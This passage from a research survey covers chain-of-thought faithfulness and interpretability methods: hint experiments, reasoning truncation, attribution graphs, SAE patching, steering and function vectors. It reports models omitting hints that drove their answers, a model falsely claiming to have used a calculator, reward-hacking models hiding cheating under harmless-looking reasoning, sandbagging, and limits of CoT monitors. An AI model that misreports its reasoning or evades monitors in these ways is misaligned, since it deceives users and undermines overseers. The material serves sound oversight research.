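| Omitted cause | The prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", and the model answers 32 as if it had done the sum itself | Remove the line and see whether the answer changes |
| Rationalisation | The model settles on 30 before writing anything, then writes steps that lead there | Ask for the answer before the model has written its reasoning |
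| Idle steps | The model writes that the hypotenuse is 16, then adds 13 without comment | Change a step and see whether the answer changes |

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) similarly classifies unfaithfulness by two sources, post-hoc reasoning (rationalisation) and spurious chains, in which the steps have no real causal connection to the question or the answer. The failures overlap, because if the model has already fixed its answer, the steps it writes don't affect that answer. But reasoning that omits a cause can still affect the answer, as when a hint leads the model to write a one-sided argument that then determines the answer.

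Lanham and colleagues point out that rationalisation isn't necessarily unfaithful. A model could apply Pythagoras's theorem internally, settle on 30, and then write down the same steps. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithfulness was more common on questions where the model had weak beliefs about the answer, while answers that stayed the same with and without written reasoning occurred mostly where its beliefs were strong. A test for rationalisation is therefore a poor substitute for a test for unfaithfulness, and vice versa.

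### Biased prompts and unmentioned hints

Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after a few worked examples, and reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position on the next question. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the models wrote detailed arguments for wrong answers without mentioning the order of the options.

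The blogger nostalgebraist explains the logic of the experiment in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. The experiment compares similar cases that differ in a biasing feature. If the feature changes the answer but appears in none of the chains of thought, the answer cannot depend only on the reasons the model gives.

Later studies put the suggested answer directly in the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual procedure:

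1. The model answers a question with written reasoning and chooses, say, option A.
2. The researcher picks one of the other options at random, say C, and asks again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. The researcher keeps only the questions on which the model switches to C.
4. A person or another model checks whether the new reasoning mentions the hint.

The third step matters because a model that ignored the hint has no reason to mention it. Chen, Benton and co-workers (2025), at Anthropic, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an injected answer only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a study by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model not trained specifically for reasoning. The difference between the two DeepSeek-R1 results suggests that the rate depends heavily on the choice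 of hints and questions.

### Shortening and altering the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues looked for idle steps and rationalisation by changing the model's written reasoning. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tasks, on which it wrote about four sentences per question. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model gave its final answer after the first sentence, the remaining sentences probably had little effect on that answer.

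To summarise the results, they plotted the share of answers that matched the final one against the amount of reasoning the model had seen, and measured the area above the curve. The area is 0 if the answer never changes. If 40% of answers match with no reasoning, 60% at the halfway point and 100% at the end, the area is 0.35.

In another test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. One question said that 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly calculated 0.3 × 0.24 = 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. So on this question the answer did depend on the text. Results for five of the tasks were:

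| Task | Area, shortened reasoning | Area, added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

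The model relied on its written reasoning most in algebra, where the reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time, and hardly at all on easy science questions. Greater reliance did not always make the model much more accurate. On the logic questions, the reasoning affected many answers but raised accuracy by only about 1 point.

Two further tests checked for computation that the text might conceal. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, so the benefit of reasoning did not come from the extra tokens alone. Having another model reword the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing. These results apply to one model from 2023, and some newer models benefit from filler tokens on certain tasks.

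Larger models seemed less faithful. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. The larger model may have needed the written reasoning less. The measure is also flawed because a model that guessed at random among four options would change its answer 75% of the time and appear to rely heavily on its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examines whether the size trend, which came from a single family of proprietary models, holds more generally.

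Even a perfect measure of how much an answer relies on the written reasoning would not measure faithfulness. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* reports Nostalgebraist's argument that an answer's depending only on the written reasoning is neither sufficient nor necessary for faithfulness. It isn't sufficient because the text might carry information in a code that readers misunderstand, and it isn't necessary because the model might carry out the same steps both internally and in writing. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge the underlying difficulty that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning.

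### Contradictions on ordinary questions

Hints planted by researchers are artificial, and models might be more faithful without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of naturally worded questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent argument each time. The researchers give preliminary evidence that the models were biased towards yes or towards no, and that their arguments justified the biased answers.

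One contradictory pair is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, since a model could report its reasoning accurately and still get one of the two answers wrong. The evidence comes from systematic contradictions, whose rates reached 13% for some production models but were only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

The last figure, 0.04%, measures how often one particular kind of rationalisation occurs in ordinary comparisons, most of which probably involve no strong bias that the model could leave out. It is compatible with the hint experiments, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out the hint about 75% of the time, because those experiments counted only questions on which a hint had changed the answer. They therefore measured how often the text omits a cause that is known to be present. Neither figure measures the share of ordinary answers that come with unfaithful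 reasoning.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found that models took illogical shortcuts in hard mathematics, making speculative answers look like rigorous proofs. A reader who can follow the mathematics can see these shortcuts, unlike a hint that the written reasoning omits.

### Hints in newer open models

*Lie to Me* (2026) repeats the hint experiment on newer open-weight models and compares the reasoning with the final answer that a user sees:

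| Model | Mentions the hint in its reasoning | Mentions the hint in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

The answers alone give almost no sign that a hint was involved. For these three models, the reasoning is far more informative than the 2025 results suggest, though users lose that advantage if a company hides the reasoning from them.

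The rates also depend on which automatic judge is used. Across all the models, one judge classed 69.7% of the texts as faithful and another classed 82.6%. The two disagreed most on hints that appealed to sycophancy. This weakens one of the paper's main findings, that models are less faithful about social pressure than about hints that involve breaking rules, because the size of that difference depends partly on the judge.

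### Looking for the process inside the network

Behavioural tests infer the process from changes in the answer, but Lindsey and colleagues traced it directly in the cosine problem and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the user's suggested answer. Barez and colleagues give numbers for what appears to be the same case. The user suggested 4, and the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. It had derived 0.8 from the suggested answer (4 divided by 5), but its written reasoning presented 0.8 as a step towards 4.

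*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that when nobody suggested an answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph indicated that it had guessed. Without the graph, a reader could tell that the claim was false but not how the model had reached its answer.

Tracing a graph for every answer takes a lot of work, so other researchers use probes. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before they write any reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes on the residual stream to detect when a hint is driving the answer. The probes could predict this before the model had written any reasoning, even when the later text showed little sign of the hint's influence.

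A successful probe doesn't prove that the model's answer is already fixed. It may detect an early tendency that the reasoning could still overturn. Cox and colleagues therefore also steered the activations. If steering the model towards another answer before it starts writing changes both the answer and the arguments for it, the early state influences the text. The written steps might still contribute to the answer, and the researcher would have to alter them as well to find out.

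### Patching features between two prompts

Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (2026), used sparse autoencoders to study two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. They gave each model school-level maths problems with two kinds of prompt. The "CoT" prompt began with three examples solved step by step, and the other contained only the problem.

They trained separate SAEs on activations from the two kinds of prompt, at layer 2 and the last token. They then replaced some feature values in the run without examples with those from the run with examples, decoded the result back into an activation, and let the model continue. The measure was the change in the log-probability of the right answer:

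change = log P(answer, patched) − log P(answer, unpatched)

With natural logarithms, a change of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Patching usually raised the probability of the right answer in Pythia-2.8B, but in Pythia-70M it had no reliable effect or lowered that probability. The larger model's features also scored higher for interpretability when the prompt contained worked examples (0.056 against −0.013), though both averages are close to zero.

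Random features often worked better than the features that differed most between the two runs, with a reported improvement from 1.2 to 4.3. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. But some of the gain might come just from passing the activation through the SAE. The paper describes drawing the random features from the whole dictionary, which had at least 10,000 entries for the larger model, so a set of twenty would probably include few active ones. Encoding and decoding the activation without swapping any features would test this explanation.

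Using separate SAEs is also a problem if the swap mixed values from both dictionaries, because entry 17 in one may not represent the same thing as entry 17 in the other.

The main limitation is that the experiment doesn't compare written reasoning with the process behind an answer, because the researchers patched the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result shows that worked examples can put useful information into an early layer, but that information might concern the solution method or just the expected format. A prompt with three answer-only examples would help separate the two. The paper belongs in this category because it claims that chain of thought makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models, but it lacks the evidence that the category requires.

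Results from two small models also don't establish a trend with size, and Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to larger models. Pythia models lack the training that teaches current reasoning models to write long solutions, and this training might change how much a model relies on the text it writes. The method could be useful in a larger model if researchers applied it to the model's own written steps.

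### The argument that chain of thought is not explanation

Barez and colleagues combine the behavioural and internal evidence into a general argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People can trust an explanation only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and it discloses the relevant causes.
2. Written reasoning often fails this standard, since models leave out hints, silently correct errors and take unreported shortcuts.
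3. The failures have a structural cause. A transformer computes along many paths in parallel, while a text describes one sequence of steps.
4. Training has so far only partly fixed the problem.
5. So written reasoning is not enough to explain an answer unless other evidence supports it.

They also argue that the problem matters in practice. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, they estimate that 244 treated it as a way to make a model interpretable. The share was 38% among 42 papers on medicine and 63% among 27 on autonomous systems. In law it was one of four papers, too few to conclude much from.

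There is strong evidence that models omit causes of their answers from their written reasoning, at least when researchers plant those causes. The structural argument, which is based on parallel computation, is less convincing. To find the square root of 144, a model might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, run a procedure for square roots and match similar problems from its training data. If someone deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12" and the model still answers 12, the line was not necessary, but it may still describe one of the routes the model used. Parallel computation makes it difficult to give a complete account, but a partial account can still be true. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning needn't match the internal computation one to one, and that much of the evidence on parallel paths comes from small models.

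The evidence is mixed on whether training makes written reasoning more faithful. Tanneru and co-workers had only partial success in making reasoning more faithful. Baker and co-workers (2025) found that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning taught it to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the same strategy. However, in Chua and Evans's study, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints about eight times as often as DeepSeek-V3, so training for reasoning may improve disclosure even if that isn't its purpose.

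Barez and colleagues' conclusion is more moderate than their paper's title. They recommend still using written reasoning for communication, but checking it with causal tests before treating it as an explanation. They also consider the view that on hard tasks the text is part of the computation, which would mean judging faithfulness task by task.

### Is an omitted hint evidence of unfaithfulness?

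Zaman and Srivastava accept that not all reasoning is faithful but argue that hint experiments often mistake incompleteness for unfaithfulness. A short text has to leave out some influences, and the hint may be one of them. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the relevant texts failed to mention the hint. They then applied other tests to these texts, including one that replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. In those cases, the reasoning affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

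To measure the effect, they separated two routes by which a hint can change the answer. It can act directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted option given prompt x and reasoning c. The subscript h marks the versions with the hint:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

With invented numbers, the calculation is:

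| Prompt | Reasoning | Probability of the hinted option |
|---|---|---|
| Without hint | Written without hint | 0.10 |
| With hint | Written without hint | 0.30 |
| Without hint | Written with hint | 0.50 |

The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.40. For the three small models, the indirect effects of the professor's hint were reliably above zero, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger when the prompt's metadata revealed the answer, while the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the right option in the examples.

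A large indirect effect is good evidence that the reasoning steps influenced the answer, but it doesn't rule out that they concealed a cause. If a hint leads a model to write a biased argument, and the model then follows that argument, the indirect effect will be large even though the reasoning misleads the reader. The effect may also be partly trivial. Lanham and colleagues noticed that models almost always state their answer near the end of their reasoning, and if the transplanted text contains "so the answer is C", we would expect C to become more likely.

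Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try several times and measured the chance that at least one text mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor's hint, this reached almost 90% with 16 attempts. They see this as a sign that single texts are incomplete. But if each text mentions the hint with probability p, the chance that at least one of k texts does is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1/8 and k = 16, this is 0.88, so a model that omits the hint seven times out of eight could get nearly the same score. The researchers reply that random disclosure wouldn't explain why the score hardly rose for the other two types of hint, but it would if p were close to zero for those hints. A user normally reads one text, so the rate for a single attempt is the relevant one.

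Their automatic judge was also weak. Only 36% of the texts it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of all the texts that mentioned the hint. The researchers repeated the comparisons with the other tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

### Tasks that the model cannot do without writing

Written reasoning can be useful for some purposes even when it is incomplete. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether it contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, and its experiments suggest that it might. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposes treating the text more as a scratchpad that helps a model with memory and planning than as a report about its reasoning. Such a scratchpad can reveal a lot about what a model is planning, even if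 it doesn't explain the model's choices.

There is internal evidence that models use text this way. Pan and colleagues describe research by Cabannes and co-workers on "iteration heads", attention heads that read earlier written steps and carry the intermediate results forward. The depth bound is another reason to expect this, since a model must write some steps down when a task needs more serial steps than one pass allows.

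Emmons and co-workers (2025) extended this to monitoring, arguing that when a model cannot answer without written reasoning, the text has to contain some of the work, which a monitor can read. The text may be a rationalisation when the model can answer without it. This would explain why hint experiments make models look so unfaithful, because copying a suggested answer requires no written steps.

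*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) challenges the argument with cases in which monitoring failed even though the model demonstrably needed its reasoning to reach the answer. Rationalisation can't explain these failures. One possible reason is that the model needs the text for one part of a task but not for the part that the monitor is meant to detect. For example, a model might need to write out a long tax calculation but need no written steps to favour the client whenever a rule is ambiguous. The paper therefore also tests cases in which the model needs the text to process the monitored property itself.

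Monitoring therefore has to be tested separately for each kind of behaviour. Baker and colleagues found that monitors reliably caught models cheating on coding tasks, while Li and Siegel had mixed results with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra.

### Do behavioural tests belong here?

Most of the evidence in this category comes from changing a prompt or a text and reading the output. This method supports causal claims but doesn't involve the model's internals, so it meets only one of the two criteria for mechanistic work.

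Experiments that edit the written reasoning are arguably an exception. The text is an intermediate state of a computation that runs over many tokens, and it carries results from the last layer back to the first. Changing "24%" to "20%" in a reasoning step and seeing the answer change resembles activation patching, but with an edit to a sentence instead of an activation. It shows both that the answer depends on the step and how the model responds when the step changes.

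The comparison fails within each pass through the network, because the edit treats that pass as a black box. If changing a sentence has no effect, the experimenter can't tell whether the model ignored it, silently corrected it or reached the same answer by another route. Whether a text is faithful depends on the internal process, so a test that never observes that process can't confirm faithfulness. Behavioural tests can still refute particular claims of faithfulness, for example when a hint changes the answer but the model presents other reasons as the whole explanation. These tests are best classed as non-mechanistic research on CoT unfaithfulness.

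## Studies that belong to more than one category

A paper with several claims is easy to place if it tests each one separately. The papers below are harder to place because the researchers use a result from one category to support or build something in another.

### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) combined discovery, circuit analysis and intervention. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. They represented the model as a graph whose nodes were the SAE features and, as in an attribution graph, the reconstruction errors. To estimate the effect of patching each node, they used the form of attribution patching that averages gradients over several points. They kept the nodes and edges whose effects exceeded a threshold.

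The method was tested on subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should choose a singular verb, even though the nearest noun is plural. Across four sentence types like this one, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. This comparison is skewed in the features' favor, because some of the nodes are errors, each of which is a whole vector, and removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. The paper also counts single entries of the residual stream as neurons, which may be why its result differs from that of Arora and colleagues, who found sparse circuits among the neurons inside feed-forward blocks.

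The second experiment used biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could learn to detect gender instead of profession. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations and found a circuit with 67 features. They read examples of text where each feature was active, checked which tokens it affected, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession. Some, for instance, promoted language associated with women. They set these 55 features to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

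| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using the balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
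| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Random guessing would get gender right 50% of the time, so a lower score is better. The researchers almost eliminated the unwanted cue without any labelled example that separated gender from profession. But they designed the experiment, so they presumably knew which cue to look for. Removing 55 of the 67 features at random would also help show how much the human labels contributed.

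The labels are a discovery result, and switching features off while the model runs is steering. The successful removal provides less evidence about the circuit, because it required only the list of features and not the edges between them. A localization method that produced the same list would have worked equally well.

The edges and the individual roles matter more in the paper's third experiment, which grouped texts automatically and found a circuit for each group. Circuit analysis found two mechanisms in a group that had seemed to contain a single behaviour, predicting the word "to". One mechanism was for words that take an infinitive (as in "want to"), and the other was for the objects of verbs or prepositions (as in "asked him to").

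### Features that respond to a concept and features that produce it

Researchers often choose a feature for steering by reading the texts where it is active. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this often selects the wrong feature. They applied the logit lens to each feature's direction to list the 20 tokens it should promote most, then calculated two scores from this list.

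The input score measures whether the feature is active on the same tokens that it promotes. The researchers took up to 100 sentences where the feature was strongly active and noted the token with the highest activation in each:

input score = share of these tokens that are on the list

The output score measures whether strengthening the feature makes a listed token more likely. The researchers gave the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and strongly amplified the feature. They took the listed token that the model then ranked highest, with rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens:

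P = (1 − r/V)·p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without

With 250,000 tokens in the vocabulary, even a token at rank 100 has a weight of 0.9996, so in practice the score is close to the rise in probability.

Two features in Gemma-2 models illustrate the difference. One is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

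In a random sample of 100 features per layer, input scores were high mainly in the first half of the network and output scores mainly in the last third. The few features that scored high on both often promoted a word that commonly accompanies the expected one, such as "lenses" for a feature whose top token was "contact".

A feature with an input score of 0 can still be related to the concept. A model predicts the next token, so a feature that promotes "hair" should be active just before the word, perhaps on "curly". The scores therefore separate features that recognise a word from features that predict it, but they can't be used to tell whether a feature represents hair. This may be why Jørgensen and Hansen could still steer towards broad topics with features they had chosen by label.

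Dropping features with low output scores improved steering on AxBench. The results for Gemma-2-9B, on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2, were:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
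| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to AxBench's published scores. Selection multiplied the score from their own rerun by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The comparison with other methods is also uneven. AxBench pairs each concept with a particular feature, so dropping a feature removes its concept from the average, whereas the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. Someone who wants to steer towards a dropped concept still needs another feature.

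Later research supports choosing features by their effects, though not necessarily by the output score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how much they changed the model's distribution over next tokens, which worked better than the output score on all three models tested. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features most correlated with a behaviour was not the best strategy. Features that pointed in a similar direction to a probe tended to steer about equally well. An SAE may split one concept into several features, and this result suggests including them.

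### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used localization to build a steering vector. They studied prompts that demonstrate a task through examples, such as "big: small, hot: cold, wet:", which the model should continue with "dry". The method has four steps:

1. Average each attention head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task.
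2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Average this rise over all tasks and keep the heads with the largest effects.
4. For each task, add up the average outputs of these heads. The sum is the task's function vector.

In GPT-J, they kept 10 of the 448 heads. They then added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. Average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries that the model could answer when given ten proper examples, was:

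| Model and intervention | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J with the average activation of a whole layer added | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J with the function vector added | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B with the function vector added | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", where x stands for a real word, it gave that word's opposite 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% of the time without it.

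Step 2 is a denoising localization experiment, so it doesn't show that the model needs any of these heads. The accuracy figures are a steering result. Todd and colleagues also make a discovery claim, that the vector represents the task. The transfer to ordinary sentences is good evidence for this, since those sentences share little with the original examples except the task.

Localization seems to have helped, because the vector from ten heads did far better than the average of a whole layer. But the layer average also contains what all such prompts share, such as their format. A difference of means would be a fairer comparison because it would remove much of that.

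Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow. The study doesn't give a circuit for any of the tasks or trace how those layers turn "wet" into "dry". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) extends the method to a harder task, testing whether a function vector can help a model understand negated sentences it has not seen before.

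### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku reasons without writing out any steps when it answers "95" to 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues traced two paths that lead to this answer. In the path for the rough size, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the path for the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

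The last-digit feature was also active outside sums written with a plus sign, including in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. If the year before a journal's first volume ends in 9, volume 36 appears in a year ending in 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Reuse in different contexts makes it unlikely that the model memorised each answer.

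In the conversation where Claude claimed to have carried the 1, the graph for its answer contained the same features. Claude's account is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9, but the graph shows an estimate of the total instead of a carry and a sum of tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to add through a separate process.

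Other models also seem to add in ways that schools don't teach. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating it. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works with circular representations of numbers. Circular representations also suit months, which repeat every year, so that six months after August is February. These findings concern how models add, so they don't show whether the models would describe the process correctly.

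### Unwritten inference and false accounts

The addition case combines implicit reasoning with a false account, which could suggest that the two always go together. Other cases from the same paper show that they don't. The table covers any written account of how the model reached an answer, including accounts given afterwards, which fall outside the strict definition of chain of thought:

| | Account matches the process | Account doesn't match |
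|---|---|---|
| Unwritten inference found | The model infers a diagnosis, chooses a question because of it, and then names the diagnosis | The model estimates the sum of 36 and 59 and finds the last digit separately, but describes carrying the 1 |
| No unwritten inference found | The model writes that it needs the square root of 64 to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows this step | The model guesses the cosine of 23423 but claims to have used a calculator |

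In the diagnosis case, the prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model answered "visual disturbances". The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder problems, which it had also represented as possible diagnoses. The model's explanation, written after its answer, was that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia.

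Lindsey and colleagues don't present this as a test of faithfulness, but the explanation mentions an intermediate conclusion that mattered in the intervention. It omits the gallbladder problems but is faithful about the main step. A model that reasons implicitly therefore doesn't necessarily give an unfaithful explanation.

The lower row is less certain because an attribution graph covers only part of the computation. The graph showed no real calculation behind the guessed cosine, but that doesn't rule one out. The hint experiments are a clearer case because copying a suggested answer takes no multi-step inference. So an unfaithful account doesn't imply implicit reasoning either.

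The cosine problem with a suggested answer also belongs in the upper-right cell. It meets the strict definition of chain of thought because the model wrote the misleading step before its final answer.

A study of both implicit reasoning and unfaithful chain of thought needs separate evidence for each. A probe may find an intermediate result that the model didn't state, but this doesn't show that the model's text is misleading. If the model gives a false explanation, it may have only guessed the answer, rather than reasoned in a sophisticated way that it failed to report.

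### What each method can contribute

Zhang and colleagues sort methods into six families for localizing and three for steering. Most methods are useful in several of this report's categories. In the table, "main" means that a method often supplies the central evidence for a category, "part" means that it supplies material or supporting evidence, and a dash means that it usually contributes little.

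| Method | Discovery | Localization | Circuits | Steering | Implicit reasoning | CoT unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | part | part | – | – | part | part |
| SAEs | main | part | part | part | part | part |
| Logit lens and Patchscopes | part | part | – | – | part | part |
| Ablation and activation patching | part | main | part | part | main | part |
| Path patching and automatic circuit search | – | part | main | – | part | – |
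| Attribution graphs | part | part | main | – | part | part |
| Adding vectors or clamping features | part | part | part | main | part | part |
| Changing the prompt or written reasoning | – | – | – | – | part | main |

A study's conclusion also applies in a second category when its experiment includes the test that category requires. If replacing Texas with California in the model's activations changes its answer from Austin to Sacramento, the experiment supports a claim about implicit reasoning and also shows that the model represents those states. Researchers who confirm a circuit by intervening on its parts in the full model also have a localization result. Testing the circuit only in isolation isn't enough, because the full model may solve the task differently.

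Researchers who discover a feature need a new experiment to test whether it can steer the model, in which they strengthen the feature and measure the output. If they start with a direction that steers the model, they also need a new experiment to check whether the model uses that direction in unsteered runs.

Localization sometimes helps with intervention, as it seems to have done for function vectors. In another case, described by Pan and colleagues, Li and co-workers traced failures of implicit reasoning to intermediate results that the model formed or used badly. They repaired some of these failures by editing particular attention blocks, with little effect on unrelated predictions. But Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. To show that a location guided a successful edit, researchers need to make the same edit elsewhere and find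 that it works less well.

A researcher who has found the circuit behind a model's answer can check for unfaithfulness by comparing the circuit with the model's written reasoning. A researcher who has instead shown that a hint changed the answer, and that the model didn't mention it, still doesn't know where in the network the hint acted or whether the model reasoned from the hint or copied it. Finding out requires patching or an attribution graph on the same prompts.

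## Other ways of dividing the field

Researchers who survey mechanistic interpretability discuss many of the same papers but group them by different principles. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, wrote for beginners who are choosing a project, so they sort research by the question a project tries to answer. They recognise three kinds of study:

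- In a feature study, the researcher asks what a model's activations represent. A targeted study tests for one property, such as whether the input is Python code, while an open-ended study tries to list every feature.
- In a circuit study, the researcher asks how the model produces a behaviour, or what one component does across many tasks.
- In a study of universality, the researcher asks whether the same features and circuits occur in other models or on other tasks.

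Feature studies correspond closely to discovery. The main difference is that Rai and colleagues treat localization as a step in a circuit study. In their workflow, the researcher chooses a behaviour that the model performs well, decides what counts as a node, localizes the important nodes and edges, explains what they do, and tests the explanation. This suits a project that ends in a circuit, but some researchers only want the location, for example to know which weights to change to remove somebody's phone number.

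Rai and colleagues don't give steering its own group either. They treat it as an application and as a way to test whether a feature affects the model. They also place chain-of-thought explanations outside mechanistic interpretability.

Universality has no equivalent among the six categories. Gurnee and co-workers compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons were universal across them. The six categories would class this as a discovery result, but that label omits the study's purpose, which was to compare models.

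Pan and colleagues also sort by research question, but all their questions concern multi-step reasoning. They can therefore discuss unwritten inference and written chain of thought together, whatever methods the studies used. However, their survey has no category for a result such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which doesn't concern reasoning.

### Localizing, decoding and steering

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) divides methods into localization, which finds what is responsible for a prediction, and decoding, which finds what information the activations contain. To explain how a model links a pronoun to a noun, for instance, a researcher might first find the attention heads responsible and then test whether their output encodes the noun's grammatical gender.

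Words in the prompt can also be responsible for a prediction, so Ferrando and colleagues include input attribution under localization. Suppose a model continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" rather than "have". A researcher can delete one word at a time and measure how far the preference for "has" falls. If deleting "report" has the largest effect, the model is probably using the right noun. This version of input attribution compares only inputs and outputs, so it falls outside the six categories.

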